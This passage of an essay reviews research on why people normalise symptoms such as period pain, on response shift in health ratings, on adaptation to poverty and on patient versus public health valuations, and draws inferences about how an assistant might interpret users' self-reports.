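Families also pass on explanations that make the pain seem harmless. Mothers in Zhu and colleagues' study told their daughters that the pain would ease after childbirth, and one participant found this easier to believe because her sister's pain had eased. Others attributed the pain to a "cold uterus", so warm drinks and heat seemed the right response. Because these explanations include a remedy or a time when the pain should ease, waiting seems sensible.

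By this point, going to a doctor can feel like making a fuss. A school nurse told one of the British participants that her heavy, painful periods were fine. The girl decided that since everyone has periods, she must be weak for not coping with hers.

*Identification and evaluation of barriers and facilitators to formal help-seeking* (Funnell, Martin-Key and colleagues, 2026) measured these worries in an online survey of 592 people in the UK with premenstrual symptoms, using rating scales and open questions. Three-quarters had worried about wasting a professional's time, and 80% had thought their symptoms were not severe enough. The most common worry, reported by 94%, was that a professional would be dismissive.

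Funnell and colleagues call this fear of dismissal the most influential factor in deciding whether to seek help. Their figures give some reason to doubt this, because 96% of the people who had sought help reported the fear, compared with 92% of those who hadn't. People who hadn't sought help were more likely to believe their symptoms weren't severe enough and to worry about wasting time. These two concerns may better explain who seeks help, although people who sought it also tended to have more symptoms.

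The reasons don't always appear in this order. Karavadra and colleagues describe women moving back and forth between refusing to see a problem, doubting their own judgment, and believing that something was wrong. One participant knew there was a problem but put it out of her mind because her partner told her to wait and she trusted him more than herself.

### Where the years go

Reports of diagnostic delay can be confusing because researchers measure it between different start and end points. De Corte and colleagues reviewed 17 observational studies published between 2018 and May 2023. The average times ranged from 0.3 to 12 years, but that range combines three different measurements.

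| What the studies timed | Range of averages |
|---|---|
| First symptom to diagnosis | 5 to 12 years |
| First symptom to first doctor's visit | 1 to 4 years |
| First doctor's visit to diagnosis | 0.3 to 8.6 years |

Estimates of the delay also vary with the source of the data. Thirteen of the studies were surveys or similar studies based mostly on patients' own reports. The other four used medical records or insurance claims and found shorter delays, with means of 2.1 to 3.7 years. People who answer online surveys about endometriosis may have had unusually bad experiences, which would make the delay look longer. Records can understate it because they begin only when a doctor writes a symptom down, so they leave out any years before a woman mentions her symptoms.

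De Corte and colleagues conclude that the longer delays typically occur after the patient has seen a doctor. In one of the studies they draw on, Tewhaiti-Smith, Semprini and colleagues' *An Aotearoa New Zealand survey of the impact and diagnostic delay* (2022), respondents with endometriosis took 2.9 years on average to see a doctor and then another 5.8 years to get a diagnosis, after seeing nearly five doctors.

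This may not be true everywhere, since all the review's studies with a known location came from rich Western countries. *Impact of Endometriosis in Women of Arab Ancestry* (Mousa, Al-Jefout and colleagues, 2021) found a more even split, with 6.0 years before the first gynecological consultation and 7.0 after it. But patients may have seen other doctors during those first six years.

Clinicians, too, are responsible for only part of the delay after a first visit. In a British survey of 101 women that De Corte and colleagues include, the median wait between seeing a general practitioner (GP) and seeing a gynecologist was a year, a delay due largely to the health system. Some of the remaining time may again be due to patients, because a woman whose doctor says that nothing is wrong may not go back for years.

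Clinicians contribute to this, and some say so themselves. For *Exploring delay to diagnosis of endometriosis, a healthcare professional perspective*, Karavadra, Thorpe and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five GPs, five gynecologists and five nurses in England. One GP said that when the cause of a symptom isn't obvious, "it is easy to normalise it as a doctor". Another said he would think twice about not referring a woman who had brought somebody with her. All five GPs worked at the same practice, so their views may not be typical, but it is worrying that a companion's presence could affect how seriously a doctor takes a patient's pain.

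The focus groups also described problems that no single clinician could fix. Appointments last ten minutes, and doctors can qualify as GPs without a gynecology placement. A nurse who performs ultrasound scans said she sometimes strongly suspects endometriosis from what a patient tells her, but if the scan looks normal, she can report only the normal result.

In *Factors contributing to the delayed diagnosis of endometriosis*, Li, Feng and Ye (2025) combined ten studies to try to measure how much each kind of cause matters. They used the standardized mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of the individual values. It was 1.94 for factors on the patient's side, such as normalizing symptoms, and 2.00 for factors on the clinician's side, such as misdiagnosis. Both effects are very large by the usual conventions. They had too little data to calculate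 a figure for the health system.

These scores deserve little weight. Four of the ten studies were interviews or focus groups, which don't normally produce two averages to compare. The highest-scoring patient factor was delay in seeking medical attention, which is part of the delay the analysis was meant to explain. The paper also gives the average delay in the United States as 4.4 years in one place and less than a year in another. The paper is more useful as a list of causes than as a measure of their size, and it doesn't show that patients and clinicians are equally responsible.

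### Cancer symptoms, bowel disease and heart attacks

Periods are unusual because they are private, they recur, and nearly half the population has them at some point. But people also normalize symptoms with none of these features.

For *Help seeking for cancer 'alarm' symptoms* (2015), Whitaker, Macleod and colleagues surveyed 1,724 people aged 50 or over from three London practices and interviewed 48 who had reported a possible warning sign of cancer. The survey didn't mention cancer, and the interviewer mentioned it only if the participant did first, so people described their symptoms much as they had understood them at the time. They had seen a GP about just over half of the symptoms.

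Some people went to the doctor because a symptom lasted, but others came to see a lasting symptom as normal for them. One man got up seven or eight times a night to use the toilet and said he had always been like that. A woman with an unexplained breast lump put it down to age. People were also more likely to seek help for some symptoms than others. All four people with unexplained bleeding had contacted a GP, compared with a third of those with a persistent cough, perhaps because bleeding is harder to mistake for something ordinary.

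*Patients' views and experiences of delayed diagnosis of inflammatory bowel disease* (Cross, Prior and colleagues, 2023) describes telephone interviews with 16 British patients. Some had blamed work stress or had been too embarrassed to describe their symptoms. The patients generally put off the first visit for weeks or months, but the median time to diagnosis was six years. Most of those who described what happened after the first visit said that GPs had mistaken the disease for something milder, such as irritable bowel syndrome, or had not taken them seriously. The participants had volunteered because their diagnoses were delayed, and their delays were exceptionally long. A systematic review cited in the paper found median delays of 2 to 26 months.

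During a heart attack, the same process happens within hours. For *Symptom Denial and Cultural Constraints* (2026), Tang, Hu and Han interviewed 16 patients at a hospital in Qingdao, China, who had all arrived at least two hours after their symptoms began. Twelve had not connected the symptoms with their heart. Eleven had had warning symptoms beforehand, and some of them had come to expect chest pain to pass. One man's earlier pains had always faded in three or four minutes, so he waited for the severe one to fade too.

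Relatives often helped these heart patients by insisting that they go to the hospital. In London, too, spouses and friends pushed people to have a cough or a mole checked. With period pain, relatives more often advised waiting, probably because most people know that chest pain can be dangerous, while many think period pain is a normal part of life. A second opinion from an assistant would likewise help only if the assistant judged symptoms by a better standard than the user did.

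We learn less from these studies about poverty than about illness. Whitaker and colleagues found no clear differences between people with more and less education, but with 48 interviews they could easily have missed one. They cite an earlier study in which people from poorer backgrounds were more likely to normalize chest pain because they had seen more ill health around them. Among the endometriosis studies that De Corte and colleagues reviewed, those that reported race and education had mostly white, highly educated participants, so we can only guess how much longer poor women wait.

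### Hindsight, false alarms and needless tests

Most of the endometriosis evidence comes from people who already know they have the disease. They can look back at a bad period at 14 and recognize it as a symptom, which neither they nor their parents could easily have done at the time. All the women Karavadra and colleagues interviewed identified their early symptoms in retrospect. After four interviews, the researchers began deliberately recruiting women who had experienced a delay. Choosing participants this way is reasonable for studying how delay happens, but it can't show how common delay is.

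These samples also leave out everyone who correctly thought a symptom was harmless. Zhu and colleagues report that about 71% of women and girls who menstruate have period pain. If 5–10% have endometriosis, then at most about one in seven of those with period pain has the disease. Urazbayeva and colleagues report that the proportion reaches 87% in some groups of women referred to specialist clinics with chronic pelvic pain. Doctors who work in these clinics and researchers who recruit there see a very different population from the one that uses an assistant.

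Cancer symptoms pose the same problem. In the London survey, 915 of the 1,724 respondents had experienced at least one warning sign in the previous three months. Few of them can have had cancer. An assistant that gave an urgent warning for every such sign would alarm about half of its older users every few months, and many of them might learn to ignore it.

Needless investigation can also harm patients. Surgeons have traditionally confirmed endometriosis by laparoscopy, an operation in which they look inside the abdomen through small cuts. A woman whose pain has another cause would face the risks of surgery without getting an explanation. Surgeons also sometimes find endometriosis by chance in women without symptoms, so even a positive result may not explain the pain.

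Patients may also take a normal test result to mean that a symptom is harmless, even though ruling out one disease doesn't show that. One of the heart patients was slower to recognize what was happening because he had previously had a normal electrocardiogram. In Zhu and colleagues' study, a woman was advised to rest and drink hot water after repeated examinations showed nothing wrong, though her pain continued.

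The studies of delay were designed to explain missed disease and did not count people who had unnecessary tests, so we can't use them to judge whether an assistant that questioned every lowered expectation about health would do more good than harm. A suggestion to see a doctor is much milder than an operation, but it can lead to one. How readily an assistant should raise a symptom therefore depends partly on how often it would be wrong.

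### When everyone agrees that the pain is normal

If an assistant checked the woman's expectation against common belief, it would probably find agreement. In *Experiences of Diagnostic Delay and Fertility Anxiety Among Women with Endometriosis*, a 2026 interview study, one participant stayed away from doctors for two years because her mother told her that women of the mother's generation had had the same pain and that it would pass with marriage. In other studies, partners, friends, school nurses and GPs gave similar reassurance.

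Health training doesn't reliably remove the belief that symptoms are normal. *Why Do Some Spanish Nursing Students with Menstrual Pain Fail to Consult* examined 202 nursing students who had never seen a professional about their pain, and most considered it normal and natural. In *Prevalence, risk factors, and management practices of primary dysmenorrhea among young females*, a survey of 445 students with period pain, medical students were not significantly more likely than others to have consulted anyone. Among those who had not sought formal advice, 71% said the pain was part of a normal cycle.

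An assistant could repeat this mistake while appearing well informed. It could tell the woman that most people who menstruate have painful periods, which is true but is also what kept the construction technician from seeing a doctor. It could ask whether her pain is worse than her mother's. If it had a saved note that a doctor once called the pain normal, it could treat the question as settled, even though that doctor may have shared the common belief.

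A threshold set by experts might catch what these comparisons miss. Zhu and colleagues note that the World Health Organization regards menstrual pain that disrupts normal activities as a valid reason for a clinical evaluation. The assistant can apply this standard knowing only that the woman spends two days a month in bed, which she has already told it. It doesn't need to know what her periods used to be like, what her relatives went through or how she would score the pain.

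The threshold is broad, since about half of the 445 students said that their pain moderately or severely affected their daily activities, and most of them probably did not have endometriosis. But meeting the threshold only means that a clinician should assess the person, and many people who meet it could benefit from ordinary pain treatment whatever the cause. The assistant can tell the woman that her pain meets the threshold without suggesting that she has a disease. None of these studies tested an assistant, so this advice is an inference from the mistakes that patients, families and doctors made.

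An assistant that arranges every trip and meeting around the woman's two days in bed, as she asked, may also remove a reason for her to seek care. Zhu and colleagues found that women often sought care once pain disrupted their work, study or sleep. *Help-seeking behaviour in dysmenorrhoea*, a 2024 survey, however, found that people whose pain interfered more with their lives were less likely to have seen a professional, although its model explained only 8% of the variation. Still, a missed exam or a lost day of work finally leads some women to make an appointment. If the assistant judged her pain by how many meetings she missed, it would see no problem, because its own planning had prevented her from missing any.

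## Whether illness and poverty shift the scale people judge by

Experts can set a threshold at which period pain deserves a doctor's attention, but there is no such threshold for most of what users say about their lives. When users say that they are coping, that their flat is fine, or that money is tight but manageable, the assistant has to decide how far to rely on their words. If long illness or poverty leads people to say "fine" about things that others would call bad, an assistant might be right to discount the word when an ill or poor person uses it. Health researchers and economists have looked for such a shift for decades, and their results give less support for discounting than one might expect.

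### Three ways for a rating to change its meaning

Researchers distinguish three forms of response shift. The examples here come from *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021).

Recalibration is a change in a person's internal standard. For example, someone with chronic back pain might rate it 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain they can imagine. Then they have a kidney stone, which causes worse pain than they had ever imagined. Afterwards they rate the same back pain 3.

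Reprioritization is a change in how much weight a person gives each part of life when judging their quality of life. For example, after a car crash permanently limits their movement, a person may give more weight to relationships than to physical abilities.

Reconceptualization is a change in what a person takes a question to be about. For example, someone who used to think of exhaustion as physical may, after going through depression, count it as part of mental health.

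Only recalibration changes the quality of life that a given score stands for. If the wheelchair user rates their life at 8 out of 10 because friendships now matter more to them than sport, their life may in fact be going well by the standards they hold. Subtracting points to correct for this reprioritization would assume that they still care about sport as much as before.

Response shift also differs from an adaptive preference, although Vanier and colleagues list adaptive preferences among its possible causes. The person with the kidney stone still wants what they wanted before, and the student could give up on a distant college without rating anything differently.

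### Rating the past a second time

Vanier and colleagues trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study of a program meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the program than before it, but said in interviews that it was beneficial. The researchers suspected that participants had begun to judge their dogmatism by a different standard. They proposed a method called the then-test, in which participants rate their earlier selves again right after rating their present selves, so that both ratings use the same standard.

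Suppose the woman with period pain does see a doctor. Before treatment she rates her quality of life at 6 out of 10, and six months later at 7. She then rates her life before treatment again, this time at 4.

- The observed change is 7 − 6 = +1.
- The recalibration is 4 − 6 = −2.
- The adjusted change is 7 − 4 = +3.

On this reading, she has learned from several months without severe pain that her original 6 was too high. The treatment improved her life by three points, but the two ordinary questionnaires show a gain of only one because her standard rose between them.

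A shift in the other direction would be more relevant to lowered expectations. A patient whose illness slowly gets worse might answer 6 both this year and next. If, next year, they re-rate this year's state as 8, the recalibration is +2 and the adjusted change is −2. An assistant comparing only the two original answers would miss the decline.

This arithmetic depends on people remembering their earlier state accurately. Vanier and colleagues describe a rival explanation, the implicit theory of change, in which people often infer their past state instead of recalling it. They start from how they are now and apply a belief about how much has changed. If the woman believes that treatments generally work, she may infer that she was much worse before and answer 4. The then-test would then show a recalibration of −2 even if her standard had not changed. A belief that little has changed would have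 the opposite effect, making her past state seem closer to her present one.

A small Norwegian study shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* (Jakola, Solheim and colleagues, 2016) reports on 73 patients with glioma, a type of brain tumor, who answered a short health questionnaire before surgery and again six months later, when they also re-rated their health before surgery. On a scale where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, their average rating of their health before surgery was 0.78 at the time and 0.77 in retrospect, so there was no recalibration on average.

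The results were different when the researchers looked separately at patients whose health had clearly improved or worsened. The 16 who got worse remembered their starting point as 0.13 lower than they had reported at the time, while the 14 who improved remembered theirs as 0.10 higher. Jakola and colleagues conclude that patients who got worse lowered their standards and patients who improved raised them.

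The results seem to contradict that interpretation. People whose standards have dropped should rate their earlier, better health higher in retrospect than they did at the time, as the slowly worsening patient does in the invented example, but these patients rated it lower. Faulty memory fits the results better, since both groups remembered their past health as closer to their present health than their original ratings had been, and many of the patients had cognitive impairments. Chance may also have contributed. A patient who happened to answer pessimistically before surgery was more likely to end up in the "improved" group and also more likely to give a higher answer when asked again.

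### How large the shifts are in illness

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) is the most complete count of this research, covering 150 studies published before 2021. Researchers detected response shift in 130 of the studies (87%), but a study needs only one positive result to be included in that total, and it may test dozens of questions for several kinds of shift. Of the 4,868 individual effects the researchers could have found, they found 793 (16%).

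The shifts were also mostly small. Median recalibration effects were usually between 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the medians for the other two forms rarely exceeded 0.15. If patients' scores on a 0 to 10 scale have a standard deviation of two points, a typical recalibration is about half a point, and the two-point shifts in the examples above would be unusually large.

How often studies find recalibration depends heavily on the method. Then-tests found it in 39% of the effects examined. Structural equation models, which look for changes over time in how a person's answers to different questions fit together, found it in 16%. Only then-tests rely on patients' memory, so recall bias could explain part of the gap, though the two methods also differ in what they can detect and in which patients researchers have used them on.

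A small average change can hide large changes in individuals, especially if some become stricter while others become more lenient. Interviews are better at showing these individual changes. *Response shifting* (Schick-Makaroff, Davey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies that used interviews or similar methods. All 14 reported response shift, but the reviewers had included only studies in which it was a major focus, so we can't infer from this how common it is. The interviews are more useful for understanding what people are doing when their ratings change.

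Some people say they have lowered the standard by which they judge their lives. In a study of patients who had received stem cell transplants, just over half described changing what they counted as a good quality of life. Several justified a positive rating by saying their quality of life was good for their age, or good "considering what they'd been through". People with spinal cord injuries described lowering their expectations to avoid disappointment.

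Others change whom they compare themselves with, perhaps without noticing. In one study, cancer patients explained their answers to the same questions at two points in their treatment. The reference group had changed in 152 of 342 comparisons. At first, most patients compared themselves with how they had been before cancer. Later they might use how they had been in the first weeks of radiotherapy, other cancer patients or people their own age. A patient could therefore answer "fairly good" both times, but mean fairly good for a healthy person the first time and fairly good for someone on radiotherapy the second.

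People sometimes leave out a problem because they don't think the question covers it. Men treated for prostate cancer tended to ignore urinary, bowel and sexual problems when rating their general health because they didn't regard them as part of their health. They reported these problems without hesitation when interviewers asked about them directly. If an assistant asked such a man about his health, he would say it was good, and the assistant would learn about his incontinence only by asking a more specific question.

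The interviews also suggest that people who adjust their standards still have limits on what they will accept. Dialysis patients described deciding early on that life on dialysis was worth living despite its restrictions. As their health declined further, some concluded that it no longer was and chose to stop treatment. Adjustment is also not always a form of giving up. Among 40 people with spinal cord injuries, the nine who had redefined their roles and found new ways to contribute reported the highest quality of life, while those who showed little or no response shift described feeling stuck.

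Ten of the 14 studies raised other possible explanations, including poor recall, difficulty putting feelings into words, and a wish to make a good impression. In a study of people with HIV, 247 participants gave a retrospective rating that differed from their original one by more than one point on a ten-point scale. When interviewers asked why, some described a changed standard, but it was also common to say that their health had got worse or better. Those who cited their health seem to have been explaining a change over time, although the question was about two ratings of the same moment.

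### Sen's claim about Kerala and Bihar

Research on poverty usually compares different people instead of following one person through an illness. Along with his philosophical argument that satisfaction is a poor measure of well-being, Sen made the empirical claim that deprived people under-report illness. The standard statement of this claim is *Health: perception versus observation* (Sen, 2002). Kerala, an Indian state with good schools and health services, has long had high rates of reported illness and low infant mortality. People in Bihar, a much poorer state, report less illness, and Americans report more than people in either state. If we took these reports at face value, Sen points out, we would conclude that Bihar is the healthiest of the three and the United States the least healthy.

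Sen argues that people's view of their own health depends on their education, the medical facilities around them and what they have heard about illness and treatment. He accepts that patients know some things, particularly what they feel, better than any observer, but thinks relying on self-perception to assess health care "can be extremely misleading".

Later Indian research confirms that people under-report disease. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) compared people's self-reports with their diagnostic test results and found that the self-reports substantially understated both hypertension and lung disease. But this doesn't show that anyone had got used to being ill. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so somebody who has never had it measured will honestly say they don't have it, however high their standards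 for good health. *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India* (Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) adds that unequal access to health care biases self-reported data on disease, since a survey that asks about diagnoses partly measures who has seen a doctor.

*Is the "good" self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?* comes closer to what Sen had in mind because it asked about perceived health. It found that 19% of Paniyas, a tribal community, rated their health as poor, compared with 24% of other groups in the area. Yet about half of Paniya households had no toilet, and 84% were below the poverty line, compared with 38% of the other households. The study concludes that the good ratings are misleading. However, when members of one Paniya community assessed their own households, they described the well-being of 91% as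 miserable, so whatever they thought about their health, they had clearly not come to see their circumstances as acceptable.

Other studies go against Sen's claim. Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, cite recent evidence that poor Indians report more illness than rich ones, as one would expect if self-reports roughly followed actual health. They also asked 2,311 adults from five Indian states to value the same hypothetical states of health.

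The researchers used the time trade-off method. A participant imagines choosing between ten years with a health problem, such as severe pain and moderate difficulty walking, and a shorter life in perfect health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the participant finds the two options equally good. If that happens at six years, the state of ill health has a value of 6/10, or 0.6. If hardship has made someone tolerant of ill health, they should give up fewer years to avoid it, and so give the state a higher value.

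Jyani and colleagues list age, religion, home state, type of family, number of dependents, substance use and current illness as significant factors in how people valued health states. They do not list wealth or education, and they conclude that Sen's explanation cannot account for inequalities in reported illness. People who were already ill valued the same health state lower than healthy people did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if illness generally made people more tolerant of poor health.

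This is good evidence that poor people in India care no less about their health. It is weaker evidence about whether they recognize illness when they have it, because the interviewer described each health state to them in full. The woman with period pain might give up several years of life to be free of severe pain and still not know that hers is treatable.

Self-ratings of health can also be informative among people with little money or schooling. *'In general, how do you feel today?'* (Hirve, 2014) studied adults aged 50 and over in villages near Pune in western India. Men who rated their health as poor had three times the risk of dying over roughly the next four years as men who rated it as good. The link was weaker among women and was not significant after adjusting for disability. Hirve found no significant evidence that the ratings predicted death less well for poorer or less educated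 people.

### Rating the same invented patient

Anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of invented people, can help show whether two people who both call their pain mild mean the same thing. Suppose both read about Rina, whose back pain keeps her from working one day a week. One calls Rina's pain mild and the other calls it severe. The first person seems to use "mild" for a wider range of pain, so their own mild pain may be worse than the second person's. With several vignettes and enough respondents, a statistical model can estimate where different groups place the boundaries between mild, moderate and severe, and adjust people's ratings of their own pain to a common scale.

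The method assumes that everyone understands Rina's condition in the same way and that people judge themselves by the standard they apply to her. The correction would be inaccurate for anyone who judges themselves more strictly or more generously than they judge others.

Hanandita and Tampubolon (2015), in *Does reporting behaviour bias the measurement of social inequalities in self-rated health*, applied the method to a survey of 3,735 Indonesians aged 40 and over, about a third of whom were asked to rate vignettes about mobility, pain, cognition, sleep, depression and breathing. People who had completed nine years of schooling judged the same condition more harshly than people who had not, so the uncorrected ratings understated the health gap between the two groups. The educated group was 3 percentage points more likely to report very good cognition before the correction and 9 points more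 likely after it. For pain, the difference rose only from 6 points to 8.

Education shifted the scale in all six areas in this sample, with less-schooled people judging health more leniently, but household wealth had little effect. This fits better with a lack of information, such as not knowing that breathlessness at 60 can be a sign of disease, than with the idea that poverty itself lowers people's standards. However, an earlier study in Indonesia found the reverse pattern for education. Hanandita and Tampubolon suggest that the difference may come from their simpler vignettes, newer data and narrower age group.

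Hirve's results from the Indian villages partly support Sen. Better-off and better-educated people rated their own memory and thinking more strictly. But Hirve found that people used different thresholds for themselves and for the vignettes, which violates the second assumption and makes any correction less reliable.

A Swedish study found the opposite pattern. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults* (Thune, Falk Erhag and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of about 3,000 people aged 60 to 85. University graduates were more likely than people with little schooling to call the same level of health "good" instead of "fair". Once the researchers adjusted for this, the graduates' apparent health advantage was no longer significant. The four health vignettes may not have worked as well as hoped, since only 55% of respondents put them in the intended order. They ranged from a person full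 of energy to one in severe daily pain.

If an assistant assumed that users with little schooling always understate their pain, it would have adjusted their scores in the right direction in one Indonesian study but in the wrong direction in Sweden.

### Whether people get used to being poor

Ratings from before people became poor help show whether they adapt to poverty. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2014) uses such ratings from a German survey that interviews the same people every year, with data on almost 54,000 people between 1985 and 2012. The paper counts people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median, and it compares each person's life satisfaction with their own at other times. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences in how people use the scale.

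Falling just below the poverty line lowered life satisfaction by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10. At half the poverty line the drop was 0.35 points, about as large as the drop after separating from a spouse. The loss stayed at roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points from the first year of poverty to the fifth and beyond, though it should have shrunk if people got used to being poor. The one clear exception was a partial recovery among women who had been poor for at least five years. It came from women who were 60 or older when they became poor, and Clark and colleagues suggest that it may have to do with widowhood.

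People who left poverty quickly could have distorted the results by leaving a selected group behind, but the researchers still found no adaptation when they dropped the shorter spells of poverty. Moving the poverty line also made little difference.

Clark and colleagues compared people before and after they became poor, so they left out anyone who was already poor when they joined the survey. Sen, however, was writing about people who had been deprived for most of their lives, many of them in countries much poorer than Germany. The German results are therefore good evidence about a user who lost their income three years ago, but much weaker evidence about one who has always been poor.

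*One man's rags are another man's riches* (Burchardt, 2004) used ten years of British survey data to compare people with the same current income but different income histories. People whose incomes had fallen over several years were less satisfied with their finances than people whose incomes had stayed level, while those whose incomes had risen were no more satisfied. People seem to adjust more to gaining income than to losing it. An assistant may therefore be more likely to find users whose expectations have moved with their circumstances among the newly well-off than among the newly poor.

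The strongest evidence for adaptation to poverty comes from Switzerland. In *The Impact of Adaptive Preferences on Subjective Indicators*, Crettaz and Suter (2013) used a survey of about 1,300 Swiss-born citizens to count how many years each had spent in poverty between 2006 and 2010. They then compared people who had similar incomes, households, education and employment at the end of that period. The table gives the estimated effect of time spent in poverty.

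| What people reported | One year in poverty | Five years in poverty |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of saying they lack an item because they can't afford it | 13% lower | About half |
| Income they say they need to make ends meet | 5% lower | 24% lower |
| Odds of reporting more difficulty making ends meet | 10% lower | 41% lower |
| Odds of being more satisfied with household income | 9% higher | 56% higher |
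| Odds of being more satisfied with life in general | No significant change | No significant change |

As the first row shows, someone who has been poor for years and has no car is more likely to say they don't want one, and an assistant could save that as a preference. But Crettaz and Suter found no such adaptation when they gave more weight to items that most of the population considers necessary. They suggest that it is harder to get used to going without something that everybody else regards as essential. Common belief seems to have helped people keep noticing what they lacked in this case, whereas it helped women accept their period pain.

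The five-year figures are uncertain because only 1.8% of the sample, about two dozen people, were poor in all five years, and the model assumes that each additional year has the same proportional effect. Crettaz and Suter also compared different people, and a person who has just fallen into poverty may still have the rent and loan payments of someone better paid. People who have been poor for longer may say they need less because they have already moved somewhere cheaper or become good at managing. In that case, their estimate would be accurate and would not show whether their standards had changed.

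The German and Swiss studies both found that long poverty does not make people more satisfied with their lives, but their results differ on satisfaction with income. Clark and colleagues found no adaptation in income satisfaction, which if anything fell the longer people stayed poor. Their result deserves more weight, at least for people who become poor as adults, because they followed the same individuals over time and had a far larger sample.

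### Being dissatisfied and still expecting little

These surveys are evidence against the idea that poor people get so used to poverty that they no longer mind it. They are weaker evidence about aspirations, meaning what people hope or try to achieve, because a person can be very dissatisfied and still not try for anything better. Breakey's resigned student, who still wants the distant college, might rate their life at 4 out of 10 but search only for the nearest one. In the German data, that student would count as someone who had not adapted.

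The Swiss question about the income people need is a little closer to measuring what they expect, but it covers only the income needed to get by, which is a low standard. The British finding that past deprivation influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in education is closer still, but it concerns their choices, and a teenager who leaves school to earn a wage may have wanted very much to stay.

Researchers can distinguish between these possibilities by changing what people believe is open to them without changing their circumstances. For example, they could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of poor school-leavers exactly what grants they would receive, then compare where the two halves applied. If the informed half applied to more distant colleges, a mistaken belief about cost must have been holding some of them back, since both halves had the same money. If there was no difference, rent,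 family ties or a preference for staying nearby would be more likely explanations. Asking the school-leavers how satisfied they were with their lives would not show which explanation was right.

### What an assistant may presume

An assistant that knows only that a user is poor has little reason to think they are easily satisfied. The German results suggest that it should take a poor user's complaint about bad housing as seriously after five years of poverty as after one. When a poor user says they are content, the assistant can't tell from their income whether they have lowered their standards. There is somewhat more reason to suspect this if they have been poor since childhood, but mainly because the best studies left such people out, so the assistant should ask rather than assume.

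The assistant may presume that illness has changed what some users mean by their ratings, but not how much or in which direction. The typical shift is too small and too variable to justify adjusting any one person's score. If the woman rates her month at 6, the assistant should not record it as a 4 on the grounds that people in chronic pain overrate their lives.

An assistant can reasonably assume that general questions miss problems, because the men with prostate cancer gave good general ratings and then described serious problems when asked. If it is helping a user prepare for a medical appointment, it could ask how many days they spent in bed, whether pain woke them at night and what they have stopped doing this year. These questions work equally well for rich and poor users, so the assistant doesn't have to guess first whose expectations are low.

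An assistant's note that a user is "feeling good" is hard to interpret six months later if the user was comparing that day with the worst week of chemotherapy. A note with the date and the comparison ("better than during chemotherapy, still can't climb stairs") would be much more useful. An assistant has an advantage over the then-test because it may still have the original description and doesn't need the user to reconstruct it. If the woman said in March that she spent two days in bed and says in September that she spent none, that improvement doesn't depend on her memory of March or on how she uses a ten-point scale. No one in these studies was using an assistant, so we can only infer how well such notes would work in practice.

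The clearest under-reporting in this research was of diseases people didn't know they had. When a user who seldom sees a doctor says they don't have high blood pressure, an assistant should treat this as unknown until someone has measured their blood pressure. It can say so without suggesting that the user's standards are too low.

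## Why the public's standard can be wrong about disability and illness

Health economists need a figure for how bad it is to be unable to walk, because health systems use such figures to decide which treatments to pay for. No device can measure this the way a cuff measures blood pressure, and economists have long argued over whether to get the figure from people who can't walk or from the general public. An assistant faces much the same choice between personal and population standards. The public's figure is an average of what people imagine, so it reflects common beliefs about illness. These beliefs often lead people to see an ordinary life with a disability as tragic, which is the opposite of the mistake with period pain, where people saw a serious problem as ordinary.

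### From a description to a number

The scale runs from 0, for being dead, to 1, for full health. Researchers usually start with a questionnaire such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. One version has three levels of severity for each, giving 243 possible health states. People value a selection of these, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest.

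One way to value a health state is the time trade-off described earlier, in which someone who would give up four years out of ten to avoid the state values it at 0.6. The literature review *Quality of life in bipolar disorder* explains another method, the standard gamble. Respondents imagine a treatment that will either restore perfect health or kill them immediately, and say what chance of success they would need to accept it. Someone who needs at least 80% values their present state at 0.8. On a visual analogue scale, people mark a point between the worst and best health they can imagine. This is simpler, but it doesn't require them to give anything up.

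A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines this value with time. Two years in a state valued at 0.5 count as one QALY.

Suppose the public values life with a certain muscle disease at 0.5, while people who have it value it at 0.7. One treatment would give a patient ten years of full health instead of ten years with the disease. Another would add ten years of life without changing the disease.

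| Treatment | QALYs gained, public's value | QALYs gained, patients' value |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years in full health instead of with the disease | 10 × (1 − 0.5) = 5 | 10 × (1 − 0.7) = 3 |
| Ten extra years of life with the disease | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 10 × 0.7 = 7 |

The two treatments are equally good under the public's value, but extending life does more than twice as much good as the cure under the patients' value. Patients' higher ratings therefore weaken their case for a cure and strengthen their case for being kept alive.

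### How far patients and the public disagree

The measured gap is usually smaller than in this example. *Mind the gap* (Peeters, 2011) combined 30 studies and found that patients gave higher values than other people by an average of 0.05 with the time trade-off, but found no significant difference with the standard gamble.

The gap depended heavily on what patients were valuing. In time trade-off studies, it was only 0.02 when both groups read the same description, but 0.24, or almost a quarter of a QALY for every year of life, when patients valued their own current health. Only three studies had patients value their own health, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the difference suggests that living in a particular health state affects valuations more than being a patient does.

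A much larger sample gives a smaller figure. *Do socio-demographic characteristics and/or health status explain the magnitude of differences* (van Dongen, van Hooff and colleagues, 2019) compared 5,037 Dutch patients' ratings of their own health with the values the Dutch public gave to the same questionnaire answers. The patients, who had chronic low back pain, gave an average rating of 0.515, while the public's average was 0.445.

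The gap was 0.022 larger among patients who had support from family and friends. The EQ-5D has no question about friends, so some patients may have rated their health higher because of good things it doesn't measure, without having lowered their standards. The gap was also larger among patients with little education than among those with a college education, which would be consistent with lower expectations, but the difference was only 0.017.

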